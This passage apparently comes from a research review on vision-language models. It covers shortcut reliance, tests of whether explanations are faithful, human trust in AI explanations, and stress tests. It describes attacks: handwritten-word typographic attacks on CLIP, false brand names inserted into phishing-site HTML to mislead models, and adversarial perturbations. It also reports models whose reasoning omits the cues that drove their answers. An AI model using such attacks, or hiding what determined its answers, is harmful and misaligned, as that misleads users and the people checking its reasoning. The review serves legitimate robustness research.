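Here GPT-4o was more accurate with text than with pictures on both parts, and with text its accuracy fell less on the hard part. The similarity method's accuracy fell very little, but it was the lowest on both parts.

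In another experiment, Ignatev and colleagues replaced every premise with "Something is happening", so that a model could do well only by using clues in the hypothesis. RoBERTa scored 51.4% on the easy part and 28.1% on the hard part, a gap of 23.3 points. With pictures, GPT-4o scored 45.5% and 37.0%, a gap of 8.5 points. GPT-4o therefore relied less on those clues than RoBERTa did, though here too the model changed along with the modality.

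The pictures also introduced errors. Of GPT-4o's 30 mistakes on the 200 pairs, 25 came from pictures that did not match the premise, often because the generator had given one character's expression to the other. The researchers had tried to prevent this by pairing a person with an animal, after finding that the generators tended to mix up two people.

Neutral hypotheses cause a problem that better drawing may not solve. If the premise mentions men standing "by the water", the text leaves open whether they are by a lake, but a picture has to show a lake, a river or the sea. On the hard part of SNLI, GPT-4o recognized 74.3% of neutral hypotheses from text and 42.8% from pictures. Ignatev and colleagues tried generating five pictures for each premise, hoping that only some would show a lake. This helped little, because the five pictures were usually the same in such details.

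## Whether explanations match the evidence used, and whether readers notice

Even if an explanation doesn't change a model's answers, it might help people catch the wrong ones. *A Comprehensive Survey on Visual Question Answering Datasets and Algorithms* (2024) reports the argument that requiring models to give explanations exposes those that merely use shortcuts. This works only if the explanation matches the evidence the model used.

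Suppose a model labels every bird pictured over water a waterbird. When a user asks for a reason, the model may write that the bird has webbed feet, because descriptions of waterbirds often mention them. If the photograph shows webbed feet, a reader who checks the explanation against it will find nothing wrong and will not know that the model will fail on a duck in a field. If the bird has no webbed feet, a reader will catch the error only if the feet are visible and the reader knows what to look for.

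A model's explanation can fail to match the evidence it used even when the model writes the explanation before the answer. Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (*Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, 2026) tracked the confidence of 18 models as they reasoned and found that they tended to reinforce an early answer rather than revise it. Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (*Journey Before Destination*) point out that a model can also reach a correct answer through steps that misdescribe the image. Researchers therefore change the input and check whether the answer and the explanation respond as they should.

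### Editing the cited evidence

In *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026), Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues edit whatever evidence a model cites and then ask the same question again. The first version of the method, in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (2025), used 120 questions about everyday photographs. The newer benchmark has 300 cases, of which 160 use everyday photographs, 80 use driving scenes and 60 are questions about how objects are arranged in space.

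The model answers a question about an image, then explains its answer in the same conversation. A language model lists up to two visible features that the explanation cites, such as the octagonal shape of a stop sign. An image editor then changes the first feature and keeps the rest of the scene as unchanged as possible. If there is a second feature, the editor changes it in the edited image.

Before using an edit, the system marks the region of the target object and compares the old and new images. More than 10% of the pixels inside the region must have changed, and less than 30% of those outside it. These limits are loose, but across 128 edits the check agreed with one human annotator 90% of the time and with another 95% of the time. Ding and colleagues retry a failed edit once and leave it out if it fails again.

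Finally, the model answers and explains again using the edited image, and a language model judges the result. For edit $i$, $AC_i$ is 1 if the new answer fits the edited image, and $EF_i$ is 1 if the new explanation relies only on things that are still true of it. Otherwise they are 0. With $k$ edits, the consistency score is

$$\text{CCS}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}AC_i\cdot EF_i$$

In one example, a model gave a racket's strings as the reason for its answer. When the editor replaced the strings with a solid surface like a paddle's, the model repeated its answer and still cited strings.

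However, an unchanged answer can be valid. If a model recognizes a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen, it should still answer "car" after the headlights are removed. The model passes as long as its new explanation doesn't mention the missing headlights.

| Model | Answer fits, first edit | Explanation fits, first edit | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
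| Pixtral-12B | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| GLM-4.6V-106B | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

Even the best of these models failed about 40% of the time. None of them is among the strongest models of late 2026.

### What failures and passes mean

Gemma's answer fitted the first edited image in 62% of cases, and its explanation fitted in 46%. So in at least 16% of cases the answer fitted but the explanation relied on something no longer in the image, which is the clearest kind of explanation failure. For Gemini, the figure is at least 10%.

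More often, the answer itself didn't fit the edited image. The model may never have relied on the racket's strings, or it may have relied on them but failed to detect that they were gone, since rackets nearly always have strings. A small experiment by Ding and colleagues suggests such perception errors are common. They asked Qwen3-VL-8B to count the wheel axles of vehicles in 48 driving scenes, without asking for reasons. It got 69.0% right on the original images but only 34.5% after the number of axles had changed. All six models also had their lowest consistency scores on the spatial questions.

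Passing the test proves even less. Suppose a model recognizes a car from its outline but names the headlights as its reason. After the headlights are edited out, it can answer "car" again, name the tyres and pass, although neither explanation gave the real reason. A model that describes pictures accurately could pass many such tests without ever reporting what determined its answers. Ding and colleagues therefore treat a pass only as a failure to find an inconsistency. A pass is more informative when the edit should change the answer and does, because the answer then responds to the edited feature.

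The scores also depend on the language model that lists the features and judges the replies. When Ding and colleagues switched from Qwen3-235B to GPT-5.2 for both jobs, Gemini's score fell from 0.60 to 0.54 with one image editor and from 0.61 to 0.53 with another. Changing only the editor changed the score by about 0.01. Across five runs with the same settings, the standard deviation was 0.036. The 0.03 gap between Gemini and GLM is therefore too small to rank them, especially because each model is tested on edits based on its own explanations. The judge's individual decisions were fairly reliable. Two people agreed on 88 of 100 edits, and the judge matched them on 83 of those 88.

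### Better reasons without more faithful decisions

In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied models that judge whether a picture persuasively conveys a message, such as "Make coffee at home". The models often judged a picture persuasive just because it contained a related object, such as a coffee machine, even when people disagreed.

Lee and colleagues trained four small models on reasons written by larger ones. Some of these reasons also covered evidence against the picture, and they varied between the overall scene and its details. They then tested the trained models' explanations for three properties. An explanation is grounded if the image supports it, and consistent if the decision follows from it. The third property, sensitivity, requires another edit. GPT-5 turns the explanation into an instruction to weaken the cited evidence, and an image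 editor carries it out. If $I$ is the original image, $I'$ the edited one, $m$ the message and $\hat y$ the model's original decision, the change in confidence is

$$\Delta=\log P(\hat y\mid I,m)-\log P(\hat y\mid I',m)$$

If the probability of "persuasive" falls from 0.8 to 0.6, $\Delta$ is 0.29. Any positive value counts as a pass, so edits that moved confidence up or down at random would pass about half the time.

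Training on reasons raised groundedness from 61.5% to 79.3% and consistency by about 9 points, averaged over the four models. Sensitivity fell on average, most clearly in LLaVA. The explanations described the images better and supported the decisions better, but the decisions did not depend more on the evidence cited. Readers can compare an explanation with the image and the decision, but they cannot see whether the decision depended on the evidence cited.

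These measurements are rough. Human annotators judged only 74.9% of the edits successful, and the automatic groundedness judgments matched human ones only moderately. Lee and colleagues suggest that sensitivity fell because the larger models' reasons included many details, some of which mattered little to the decision.

### Misleading cues that explanations leave out

Researchers can also plant a cue that they know affects the answer, then look for it in the explanation. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, asked models which of two objects was closer to the camera. The cue might be a written hint or a thicker box around one of the objects. Each question had two versions, one with the cue favouring the right answer and one with it favouring the wrong answer. If a model's answer followed the cue, a faithful explanation would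 mention it.

Most models almost never mentioned the cue in their explanations. Models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning mentioned it much more often, but even they mentioned visual cues less than written ones. Experiments on Waterbirds and CelebA supported these findings. Explanations are therefore least likely to expose the visual shortcuts that a reader would most want to know about. In some explanations, the model argued for the correct answer and then abruptly gave the other one, which is a different warning sign.

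A model can mention a cue in its explanation and still be misled by it. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 50 pictures of coloured polygons about which it answered correctly without any cue. When marks on the image pointed to a wrong answer, the model chose that answer 44 times, and 40 of its explanations didn't mention the marks. When a written hint also supported that answer, the model made 49 errors, but only 6 of its explanations left out both cues. Adding the hint therefore made the explanations more open by the usual measure, even though the model made more errors.

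The explanations were also incomplete. Of the 49 errors, 35 came with an explanation that mentioned only the written hint, and just 8 with one that mentioned the marks. Asking the model to state its visual evidence and acknowledge any cues reduced the number of errors with no mention of a cue from 6 to 0 on 40 of the pictures, but the total number of errors stayed at 39.

Rahimiakbar and colleagues also ran small tests of both cues on newer models. On questions about artistic style and visual similarity, GPT-6 Luna followed the cues in 19 of 22 cases and never mentioned them. On recoloured photographs, it followed them in none of 48. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite followed them on 20 of 42 polygon pictures and mentioned them every time, while Claude Haiku 5.5 followed them on 15 of 36 and twice failed to mention them. The samples are too small to rank these models, but they show that readers can't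 assume a recent model will disclose a cue.

Another experiment tested whether the reasoning itself determines the answer. Rahimiakbar and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B 50 recoloured photographs with misleading cues and supplied text for it to continue from:

| Text supplied before the answer | Correct answers out of 50 |
|---|---|
| The model's reasoning with the cues | 3 |
| Its reasoning without the cues | 30 |
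| Only the answer it had given without the cues | 38 |
| Its reasoning without the cues, with the answer removed | 1 |

The answer alone helped more than the reasoning that led to it. Removing the answer left mostly general remarks about how to solve the problem, so the last row doesn't show that specific visual reasoning is useless. But readers could easily mistake the 54-percentage-point difference between the first two rows for the effect of better reasoning.

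### Asking a model which input it needs

A user can also ask a model whether it needs the image. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, checked the replies of ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. In one task, a model listed a film's genres from its plot summary and poster. It also stated what it would have answered from the summary alone and from the poster alone, and the researchers then gave it each one separately to check.

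For 48.8% of films, according to the models, the summary alone would have produced the same answer and the poster alone would not. In tests, this was true of 25.5%. For 14.3% of films, according to the models, neither input alone would have been enough, compared with 38% in the tests.

Models also underestimated how often a missing input would change their answers. When they had only the summary or only the poster, adding the other changed the answer for 70.1% of films in the median test. The median predicted rate of change was never above 9.6% on any of the study's four tasks. Some of the changes may be minor, because adding or dropping a single genre counts as a new answer.

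The models' predictions also depend on how the question is worded. The original prompt included a remark that repeating the current answer was normal if the missing input would add nothing. When Javadov and colleagues removed this remark for two models, the predicted rate of change for films rose from 10.3% to 32.0%. Across four alternative wordings, these two models still predicted too little change in 52 of 64 comparisons. A model's statement that it has enough information is therefore weak evidence that it does.

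### Predicting a model's mistakes

Even an imperfect explanation might help people learn when a model fails. In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) tested this with 280 online workers. Each worker saw 100 images with the same question, such as "Is it raining?", and predicted either whether a model would answer correctly or what its answer would be. The first 50 images were for practice.

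Practice with feedback made workers much better at predicting the model's behavior. Without feedback, workers correctly predicted whether the model would succeed or fail 62.7% of the time. Workers who were shown what the model had done after each practice image were right 13 percentage points more often. Accuracy at predicting the model's exact answer rose from 21.3% without feedback to 51.1% with it.

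Explanations made no significant difference, with or without feedback. Workers saw a chart of the model's confidence in its top five answers, a map of its attention, or a Grad-CAM map, which highlights image regions that contributed to an answer. The maps contained some useful information that people evidently didn't extract. A small network given the question and the Grad-CAM map predicted failures with 73% accuracy, compared with 65% for one given the question and image features.

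Text and pointing helped in the guessing test of Park and colleagues, which seems to conflict with this. But Park's participants knew the correct answer, so a reason that supported a different one revealed the error. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also did not test written reasons.

### Clinicians with text, maps or both

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared written and visual explanations of an AI system's suggestions about chest X-rays. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays. For each X-ray, the AI system suggested a finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant decided whether it was absent, maybe present or definitely present. The suggestion came with no explanation for 20 X-rays, a saliency map for 20, a written reason for 20, and both a map and a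 written reason for 20.

The suggestions were right 70% of the time. Participants thought they were using four different systems, but the same image classifier made all the suggestions.

Average accuracy across all the X-rays did not differ significantly between conditions. But when the advice was wrong, participants given only a written reason were 6.2 points less accurate than those given only a map, and 7.3 points less accurate than those given both. Participants agreed with the advice 67.3% of the time when it came with text alone, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions.

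| Measure | No explanation | Map | Text | Text and map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean preference rank (1 is best) | 2.98 | 3.11 | 1.85 | 2.05 |
| Seconds per X-ray | 36.0 | 39.6 | 42.8 | 43.1 |

Participants therefore preferred the explanation that made them most likely to accept wrong advice. They also thought the system with maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text.

The effect depended on how accurate the explanation was, which is separate from whether the advice was right. A written explanation might correctly describe a shadow in the lower lung but wrongly attribute it to pneumonia. Three radiologists rated how much correct information each explanation contained. When wrong advice came with a relatively accurate written explanation, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with it than when they had no explanation. More accurate details can thus remove a clue that the advice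 is wrong.

An explanation helps most if it is accurate when the advice is right and visibly flawed when the advice is wrong. In such cases, text and map together raised accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation, 4.5 over the map alone and 7.1 over text alone. When the explanation was flawed but the advice was right, or the explanation was accurate but the advice was wrong, accuracy fell by 4.9 points with maps and by 3.9 with both, although the 3.9-point fall was not quite significant. Clinicians can't tell in advance which kind of case they have, so they can't use explanations only where they help.

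Kayser and colleagues registered the study's design in advance, but they made many comparisons. After a correction for this, some effects were no longer significant, but the benefit of combining text and maps in the helpful cases remained significant.

### Readers who cannot see the image

Unlike the clinicians, who could check each explanation against the X-ray, a blind person who asks a model about a photograph can't check the explanation against the image. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) imitated this situation by giving people a question, a model's answer and its written explanation, but not the image, and asking them to judge whether the answer was correct.

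The researchers added two scores. For *visual fidelity*, GPT-4o turns the explanation into yes-or-no questions and checks them against the image, and the score is the share that it confirms. *Contrastiveness* measures whether the explanation supports the chosen answer $a_0$ more than the alternatives. If $P(a)$ is the probability that the explanation implies answer $a$, according to another model, the score is

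$$S=\frac{P(a_0)}{\sum_{a}P(a)}$$

In one example, a model said a photograph was taken at noon, when the right answer was afternoon. Its explanation cited the shadows and a clock, but not the time on the clock. The explanation implied "noon" with a probability of 0.98 and "afternoon" with 0.72, which gave a contrastiveness score of 0.57. The explanation's visual fidelity score was 0.50, because some details were wrong. The product of the two scores, about 0.29, gives the reader a reason not to trust the explanation, even though it sounds convincing.

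Showing people this product raised their accuracy by 11.1 points on one set of questions, compared with showing only the explanation. It also reduced how often they believed a wrong answer by 15.4 points. Each condition had 30 participants, and the analysis excluded "unsure" replies. How the score was labeled made little difference, but scores that better matched the model's accuracy helped people more.

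The study had no condition without an explanation, so it doesn't show whether the explanations helped or harmed. The improvement came from a second system that had access to the image and could check the first system's statements. He and colleagues warn that people might come to rely too much on the scores as well.

### Whether people and models make fewer errors together

Text can increase accuracy simply by making people agree with a model more often, but that benefit depends on the model being right. Suppose that a proportion $p$ of its advice is right, and that explanations make people accept an extra proportion $d$ of both right and wrong advice. Their accuracy changes by

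$$dp-d(1-p)=d(2p-1)$$

In Kayser's study, $p$ was 0.7, and text increased agreement by 3.5 points compared with the other conditions. If that increase had been the same for right and wrong advice, accuracy would have risen by 1.4 points. If the system moved to a hospital with different X-ray equipment and $p$ fell to 0.5, text would no longer improve accuracy, and at 0.4 it would lower accuracy by 0.7 points. Text that merely persuades therefore makes the person and model together less robust to distribution shift, because it reduces accuracy most when the model is least reliable.

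Other research suggests that people respond to the presence of an explanation more than to its content. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a study in which people treated explanations as a general sign of competence. When the model was wrong, they did best in the conditions they trusted least. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people made a choice and then saw the AI's suggestion. They followed it about a third of the time when it was wrong, and text was most convincing to those with no experience of AI. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) cites a study of architectural styles in which incorrect written explanations made people worse at the task even when they later worked alone.

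People are more likely to question a decision when its text and visual explanations conflict, according to earlier work described in *AI Knows Best?* (2025). But if both explanations are wrong, together they can mislead people more than either would alone. Combining them therefore helps most when they fail in different cases, which is hard to ensure when both come from the same model.

Aids that show how reliable a particular answer is have worked better. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), showing people how certain the AI was significantly improved their judgment of when to rely on it, while neither written nor visual explanations did. Feedback helped Chandrasekaran's workers, and checks against the image helped He's participants. So far, adding text or images to an answer has not by itself made people reliably better at catching a model's errors. Combining text and maps did so for clinicians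 only when the quality of the explanation matched the quality of the advice.

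## Stress tests of released image and text models

In a stress test, researchers give a released model inputs that are likely to make it fail. These tests can reveal failures that exist only because a model handles both images and text, but they can't isolate what language contributed, because released models also differ in data, size and training method. The results also depend on the choice of inputs, and researchers often pick ones that a particular model gets wrong.

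### Animals on unusual backgrounds

Most standard tests of robustness target the weaknesses of ImageNet classifiers. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) suspected that these tests overstate the robustness of CLIP, which may have learned other shortcuts from its own training data. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, they therefore introduced CounterAnimal, a test built around CLIP's weaknesses.

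They collected 300 to 800 photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a website for wildlife observations, removed unclear ones and labelled the backgrounds. They then ran a small CLIP model trained on LAION-400M and kept the 45 animals for which its accuracy differed by more than 5% between backgrounds. For each animal, photographs with the background on which the model was most accurate formed the "easy" group, and those with the background on which it was least accurate formed the "hard" group. The model recognized 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass.

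Across all the animals, this model's accuracy fell from 67.1% on easy photographs to 37.0% on hard ones. Other CLIP models also lost accuracy, usually more than ImageNet classifiers did. Wang and colleagues concluded that the classifiers were more robust to these shortcuts.

The selection was reasonable for finding CLIP's weaknesses, but it makes the comparison with classifiers unfair. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues repeated the procedure with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet as the model that sorts the photographs, and the ranking largely reversed. The table shows how many percentage points each model lost between easy and hard photographs:

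| Model | Training data | Loss when CLIP sorted the photographs | Loss when ResNet-50 sorted them |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 (sorted the first set) | LAION-400M | 30.2 | 19.7 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 | OpenAI's | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's | 15.1 | 14.1 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | DataComp | 9.4 | 11.8 |
| Classifier, ResNet-50 (sorted the second set) | ImageNet | 15.4 | 27.7 |
| Classifier, ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 15.5 | 22.9 |
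| Classifier, ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 7.7 | 12.7 |

The same reversal appears between models that are equally accurate on easy photographs. On the set sorted by CLIP, the DataComp CLIP model and ConvNeXt-L both score about 89% on the easy group, but CLIP scores 1.6 points lower on the hard group. On the other set, the same CLIP model and a smaller ConvNeXt both score 88.9% on the easy group, but CLIP scores 3.2 points higher on the hard group. Both kinds of model rely on backgrounds, but not always on the same ones.

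Selection also exaggerates the loss of the model used for sorting, because some of its extreme results will be due to chance or the wording of the prompt. That CLIP model's loss fell from 30.2 to 23.5 points when Wang and colleagues averaged 80 prompts instead of using one.

CLIP models lost less accuracy when they were larger or trained on carefully filtered data. More data alone did not reliably help. Among models with the same ViT-L/14 encoder, the one trained on 400 million LAION pairs lost 17.6 points, the one trained on two billion lost 16.0, and the one trained on DataComp's filtered collection lost 9.4.

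Wang and colleagues also extended Xue and colleagues' theory about cows and camels to stronger backgrounds. Let $\mu$ be the strength of the background signal relative to the animal signal, and $\sigma^2$ the variation between individual animals. If the background almost always matches the animal in training and varies little itself, CLIP's accuracy on mismatched pictures is about

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\sigma^2+2-2\mu}{(1+\sigma^2)\,\sigma}\right)$$

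where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. With $\sigma^2=1$ and equally strong signals, this gives the 69% in Xue and colleagues' example. If the background signal is twice as strong, it gives 31%, which is worse than guessing. Contrastive training with detailed captions therefore protects a model only from shortcuts that are not too strong.

### How much of the loss comes from the background

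Models may lose accuracy on hard photographs for reasons other than the background. A polar bear on grass, for example, may also be further away or partly hidden. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) tested this by cutting out the animal, placing it on plain gray and enlarging it. For a ViT-L/14 CLIP model, the accuracy gap between easy and hard photographs fell from 15.0 to 8.5 points. More than half of the gap remained without the background, which suggests that many of the hard photographs are hard for other reasons.

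The same method helped much more on other tests, raising CLIP's worst-group accuracy from 83.6% to 96.0% on Waterbirds and from 87.2% to 100% on UrbanCars. Separating the object from the background made the model more robust on these tests, but the separation happened in the pixels, before CLIP processed the image, and did not come from language.

These results are also an upper limit, because the method used the correct label to decide which region contained the object. When it chose the region without using the label, Waterbirds accuracy rose only to 86.8%, and accuracy on ImageNet-9, another test with misleading backgrounds, fell from 91.9% to 88.6%.

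Published results for the same test can differ greatly. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that OpenAI's CLIP recognized 88.3% of waterbirds on water and 70.1% on land. The starting accuracy for the worst group was 83.6% in Rubinstein and colleagues' study and 22.4% in Joseph and colleagues'. The studies used different versions of CLIP or different ways of classifying, so a single figure is weak evidence of how robust CLIP is in general.

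*From What to How* (2025) found CLIP more robust to shortcuts than linear classifiers, the opposite of CounterAnimal's result. It looked for parts of CLIP that contributed unexpectedly strongly to a prediction, then inspected what those parts responded to. It found more than 220 failures this way and added 50 already known shortcuts. However, CLIP was more likely than the linear classifiers to confuse the meanings of ambiguous names, such as "crane" the bird and "crane" the machine, and to be misled by words written in the image.

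### Written words in images

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found single neurons in CLIP that respond to the same concept in photographs, drawings and written names. One responds to images of spiders, the comic-book hero Spider-Man and the word "spider".

People can fool CLIP with pen and paper, in what OpenAI calls a typographic attack. The Decoder reported that CLIP classified an apple with a handwritten "iPod" note as an iPod, and a dog as a pizza when the picture contained the word "pizza". One of CLIP's neurons responds both to piggy banks and to the string "$$$", so adding dollar signs to a picture of a dog could make CLIP classify the dog as a piggy bank.

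CLIP's training encourages its image encoder to read text in images. If a photograph of a shop with the sign "bakery" has the caption "our local bakery", an encoder that reads the sign can easily match the photograph to its caption. The loss then pulls images of the written word and pictures of bread towards the same text vector. An ordinary classifier benefits from reading only if written words help predict its fixed set of labels.

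Suppose CLIP gives a photograph of an apple a similarity of 0.25 with the prompt "apple" and 0.15 with "iPod". If adding a note with "iPod" written on it raises the second similarity by 0.15, to 0.30, CLIP labels the photograph "iPod". CLIP can still represent the apple well, but the comparison with the prompts doesn't distinguish an object from its written name.

OpenAI suggests that the weakness comes from the same abstraction that helps CLIP recognize sketches and cartoons. If so, joint training can make a model more robust to changes in style while creating a new way to attack it. Joint training also fails to separate what an object is from what is written on it.

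*From What to How* found that larger CLIP models coped better and that more detailed prompts helped, particularly against written words. The defences described earlier remove features or attention heads that carry information about written text, but a system that must read documents or road signs can't lose the ability to read. It has to read the words without treating them as a label for everything else in the image. Image inputs also create more opportunities for misuse, because people can put misleading or harmful content in pictures as well as in text.

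### Text that contradicts the image

Many newer models accept a question, an image and further text, such as a retrieved document. In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the text is wrong. For each question about an image, GPT-4o wrote one description that supported the right answer and another that supported a wrong one. A third version used an unrelated Wikipedia passage instead. The prompt included a warning that the text might contain errors.

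They tested ten models on everyday photographs (VQAv2), scanned documents (DocVQA), mathematics problems with figures, and screenshots of websites. To measure which input a model preferred, they kept only the questions for which it gave different answers from the image alone and from the text alone. If $p_{\text{text}}$ and $p_{\text{image}}$ are the proportions of these questions on which it kept each answer when it had both inputs, its text preference is

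$$\text{TPR}=\frac{p_{\text{text}}}{p_{\text{text}}+p_{\text{image}}}$$

| Model | Photographs, no added text (%) | Photographs, false text (%) | Text preference, photographs (%) | Documents, no added text (%) | Documents, false text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9 | 68.2 | 9.6 | 87.0 | 84.6 |
| GPT-4o | 78.4 | 70.8 | 27.1 | 85.0 | 73.6 |
| Claude Haiku | 50.1 | 25.5 | 82.7 | 68.8 | 40.2 |
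| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5 | 50.8 | 29.2 | 90.5 | 57.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5 | 28.7 | 85.5 | 53.6 | 10.0 |

False text did little harm to Claude Sonnet but cut LLaVA's accuracy on photographs by almost two-thirds. Accuracy without the text did not predict the size of the drop, since Qwen started with the highest score and still lost 35 points. Qwen's low text preference is misleading because the ratio counts only answers that match the image or the text. If a model keeps the image's answer on 30 of 100 questions, switches to the text's answer on 20 and gives another answer on 50, its text preference is only 40%, even though it changed its answer on 70 questions.

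Relying on text sometimes helps. The supporting descriptions raised LLaVA's accuracy on photographs from 79.5% to 92.3%, while unrelated passages left it unchanged. The model could ignore obviously irrelevant text, but it couldn't tell true descriptions from false ones, even though the image contained the evidence.

Telling LLaVA to focus on the image raised its accuracy with false text only from 28.7% to 34.3%. Fine-tuning it on 1,000 examples that included true, false and unrelated text raised that accuracy to 71.3%, but lowered accuracy from 92.3% to 87.6% with true text and from 79.5% to 77.5% with no added text. The fine-tuning helped much less on mathematics problems, where LLaVA's average accuracy across the three kinds of text rose from 41.0% to 41.6%.

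The website test shows how an attacker could exploit this. Models had to identify a site's brand from a screenshot and the site's HTML code. The creator of a phishing site can insert a false brand name into that code. Doing so reduced the accuracy of Molmo-7B, an open model, from 87.4% to 41.4%, but did not reduce the accuracy of GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet.

Deng and colleagues suggest that models trust text because they learn from far more text than images. Their upper bound on the error for multimodal data includes a conflict between the two kinds of data, weighted by $N/(N+M)$, where *N* is the number of text-only training examples and *M* is the number of multimodal ones. For text-only data, the weight is $M/(N+M)$. With nine text examples for every multimodal one, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. But these are only upper bounds, so they don't prove that the imbalance causes the preference.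 Model size also had some effect, with text preference in the LLaVA family falling from 85.5% in the 7-billion-parameter model to 67.6% in the 34-billion-parameter model.

### Images that contradict common knowledge

A model can also favour knowledge from training over the image it is given. Vo, Dang and colleagues (*Vision Language Models are Biased*, 2025) showed models pictures of familiar things with one detail changed, such as a dog with five legs or an Adidas-like logo with four stripes, and asked neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

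The five models tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered ones, they averaged 17.05% accuracy, and 75.7% of their answers matched the familiar version.

| Altered subject | Mean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Animals with an extra leg | 2.1 |
| Car and shoe logos | 6.1 |
| Flags | 9.3 |
| Chess pieces | 26.3 |
| Game boards | 2.3 |
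| Optical illusions, original and altered | 50.9 |
| Grids with one unusual cell | 22.4 |

The questions about the illusions were yes-or-no, so 50.9% is close to chance. Without the illusions, the average falls to 11.4%. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had similar difficulties. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%.

Perfect accuracy on the original pictures therefore doesn't show that a model counted, since it could have recognized a dog and recalled that dogs have four legs. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) examines more broadly whether benchmarks really test vision.

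Removing the background raised accuracy from 17.1% to 38.1% and reduced the share of familiar answers from 75.7% to 35.1%, which suggests that the background helps trigger the familiar answer. But about a quarter of the answers without the background were wrong in other ways, so the models also had trouble counting.

Vo and colleagues suspect that the language model overrides what the image encoder detects. As evidence, they report that a linear classifier trained on the encoders' features counted legs with 95.3% accuracy. The extra leg was therefore detectable from those features, though the classifier had the advantage of being trained for this task and might have picked up traces left by the image editor.

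The familiar answers need not come from language, however, since models also learn from photographs that dogs have four legs. The grids had no familiar version, yet more than half of the models' wrong answers on them followed the pattern of the surrounding cells. Writing the subject's name, such as "Adidas", on the altered picture tests the influence of language more directly. This lowered accuracy by another 2 to 6 points, a much smaller effect than that of the background.

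Accuracy on a subset of the questions rose to about 40% as models reasoned for longer, then declined. Telling models to rely only on the image or showing them examples of altered pictures helped little. Models explicitly trained to count did better, averaging 36.0%.

*CounterCount* (2026) continues this work by testing how prior knowledge affects counting. Other results from 2026 suggest that the weakness now depends heavily on the task. In the small tests by Rahimiakbar and colleagues, for example, misleading cues swayed GPT-6 Luna on most questions about style and similarity but never on recoloured photographs.

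### The same content as text and as an image

A model that handled both modalities equally well would give the same answer whether information came as words or as a picture. Deng and colleagues' data allow a rough comparison. GPT-4o answered 78.4% of the everyday questions correctly with only the photograph and 90.1% with only the description that supported the right answer. For Molmo-7B, the figures were 76.3% and 89.0%.

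The description is easier to use because GPT-4o wrote it knowing the correct answer and left out irrelevant details. Ignatev and colleagues avoided giving text this advantage by turning the premise into a picture. GPT-4o still did better with text on the SNLI dataset, but the image generator had introduced mistakes into the pictures.

Menon and colleagues' ASCII art test comes closest to holding the content fixed, because the image contained the same characters as the text. GPT-4o did only slightly better with the text than with the image, but it did far better when it drew its own pictures than it did with either. The form in which a model receives information can therefore matter more than whether it is text or an image.

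### Prompts that favour shape or texture

Language can also help a model use one visual feature rather than another. Researchers test this with images whose shape and texture belong to different classes, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. If a model answers "cat" for 60 such images and "elephant" for 40, its shape bias is 60%. A preference for shape should help when textures change, as they do between photographs and sketches.

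*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) found that the prompt could change this preference in models that answer questions about images, without much effect on accuracy. Replacing the words "shape" and "texture" with synonyms also worked to some extent, so the effect did not depend on a single word.

But the prompts were better at increasing reliance on texture than on shape. Neutral prompts often gave about the same results as prompts that favoured shape, probably because the models already tended to rely on shape. Automatically generated prompts increased reliance on texture more than handwritten ones did, but increased reliance on shape by about the same amount.

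A prompt can have this effect only if the model keeps information about both shape and texture. The representation doesn't have to be disentangled, since a later part of the model can extract the two features even if they are mixed together. A change in shape bias also doesn't show that the model is more accurate on sketches.

Prompts might also reduce models' reliance on backgrounds, which is the aim of *SAGE*, by Ye, Wang and colleagues. Users could then correct a model without retraining it, but only if they know which feature is misleading. In tests with false text and altered logos, telling models to look at the image was not enough.

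### Adversarial perturbations

Training with text does not seem to make released models more robust to small, deliberately chosen changes to an image. Devillers and colleagues found that CLIP and VirTex were less robust to such attacks than ordinary image classifiers.

To attack CLIP, someone looks for a change $\delta$ to the image $x$ that makes a wrong caption fit better than the right one:

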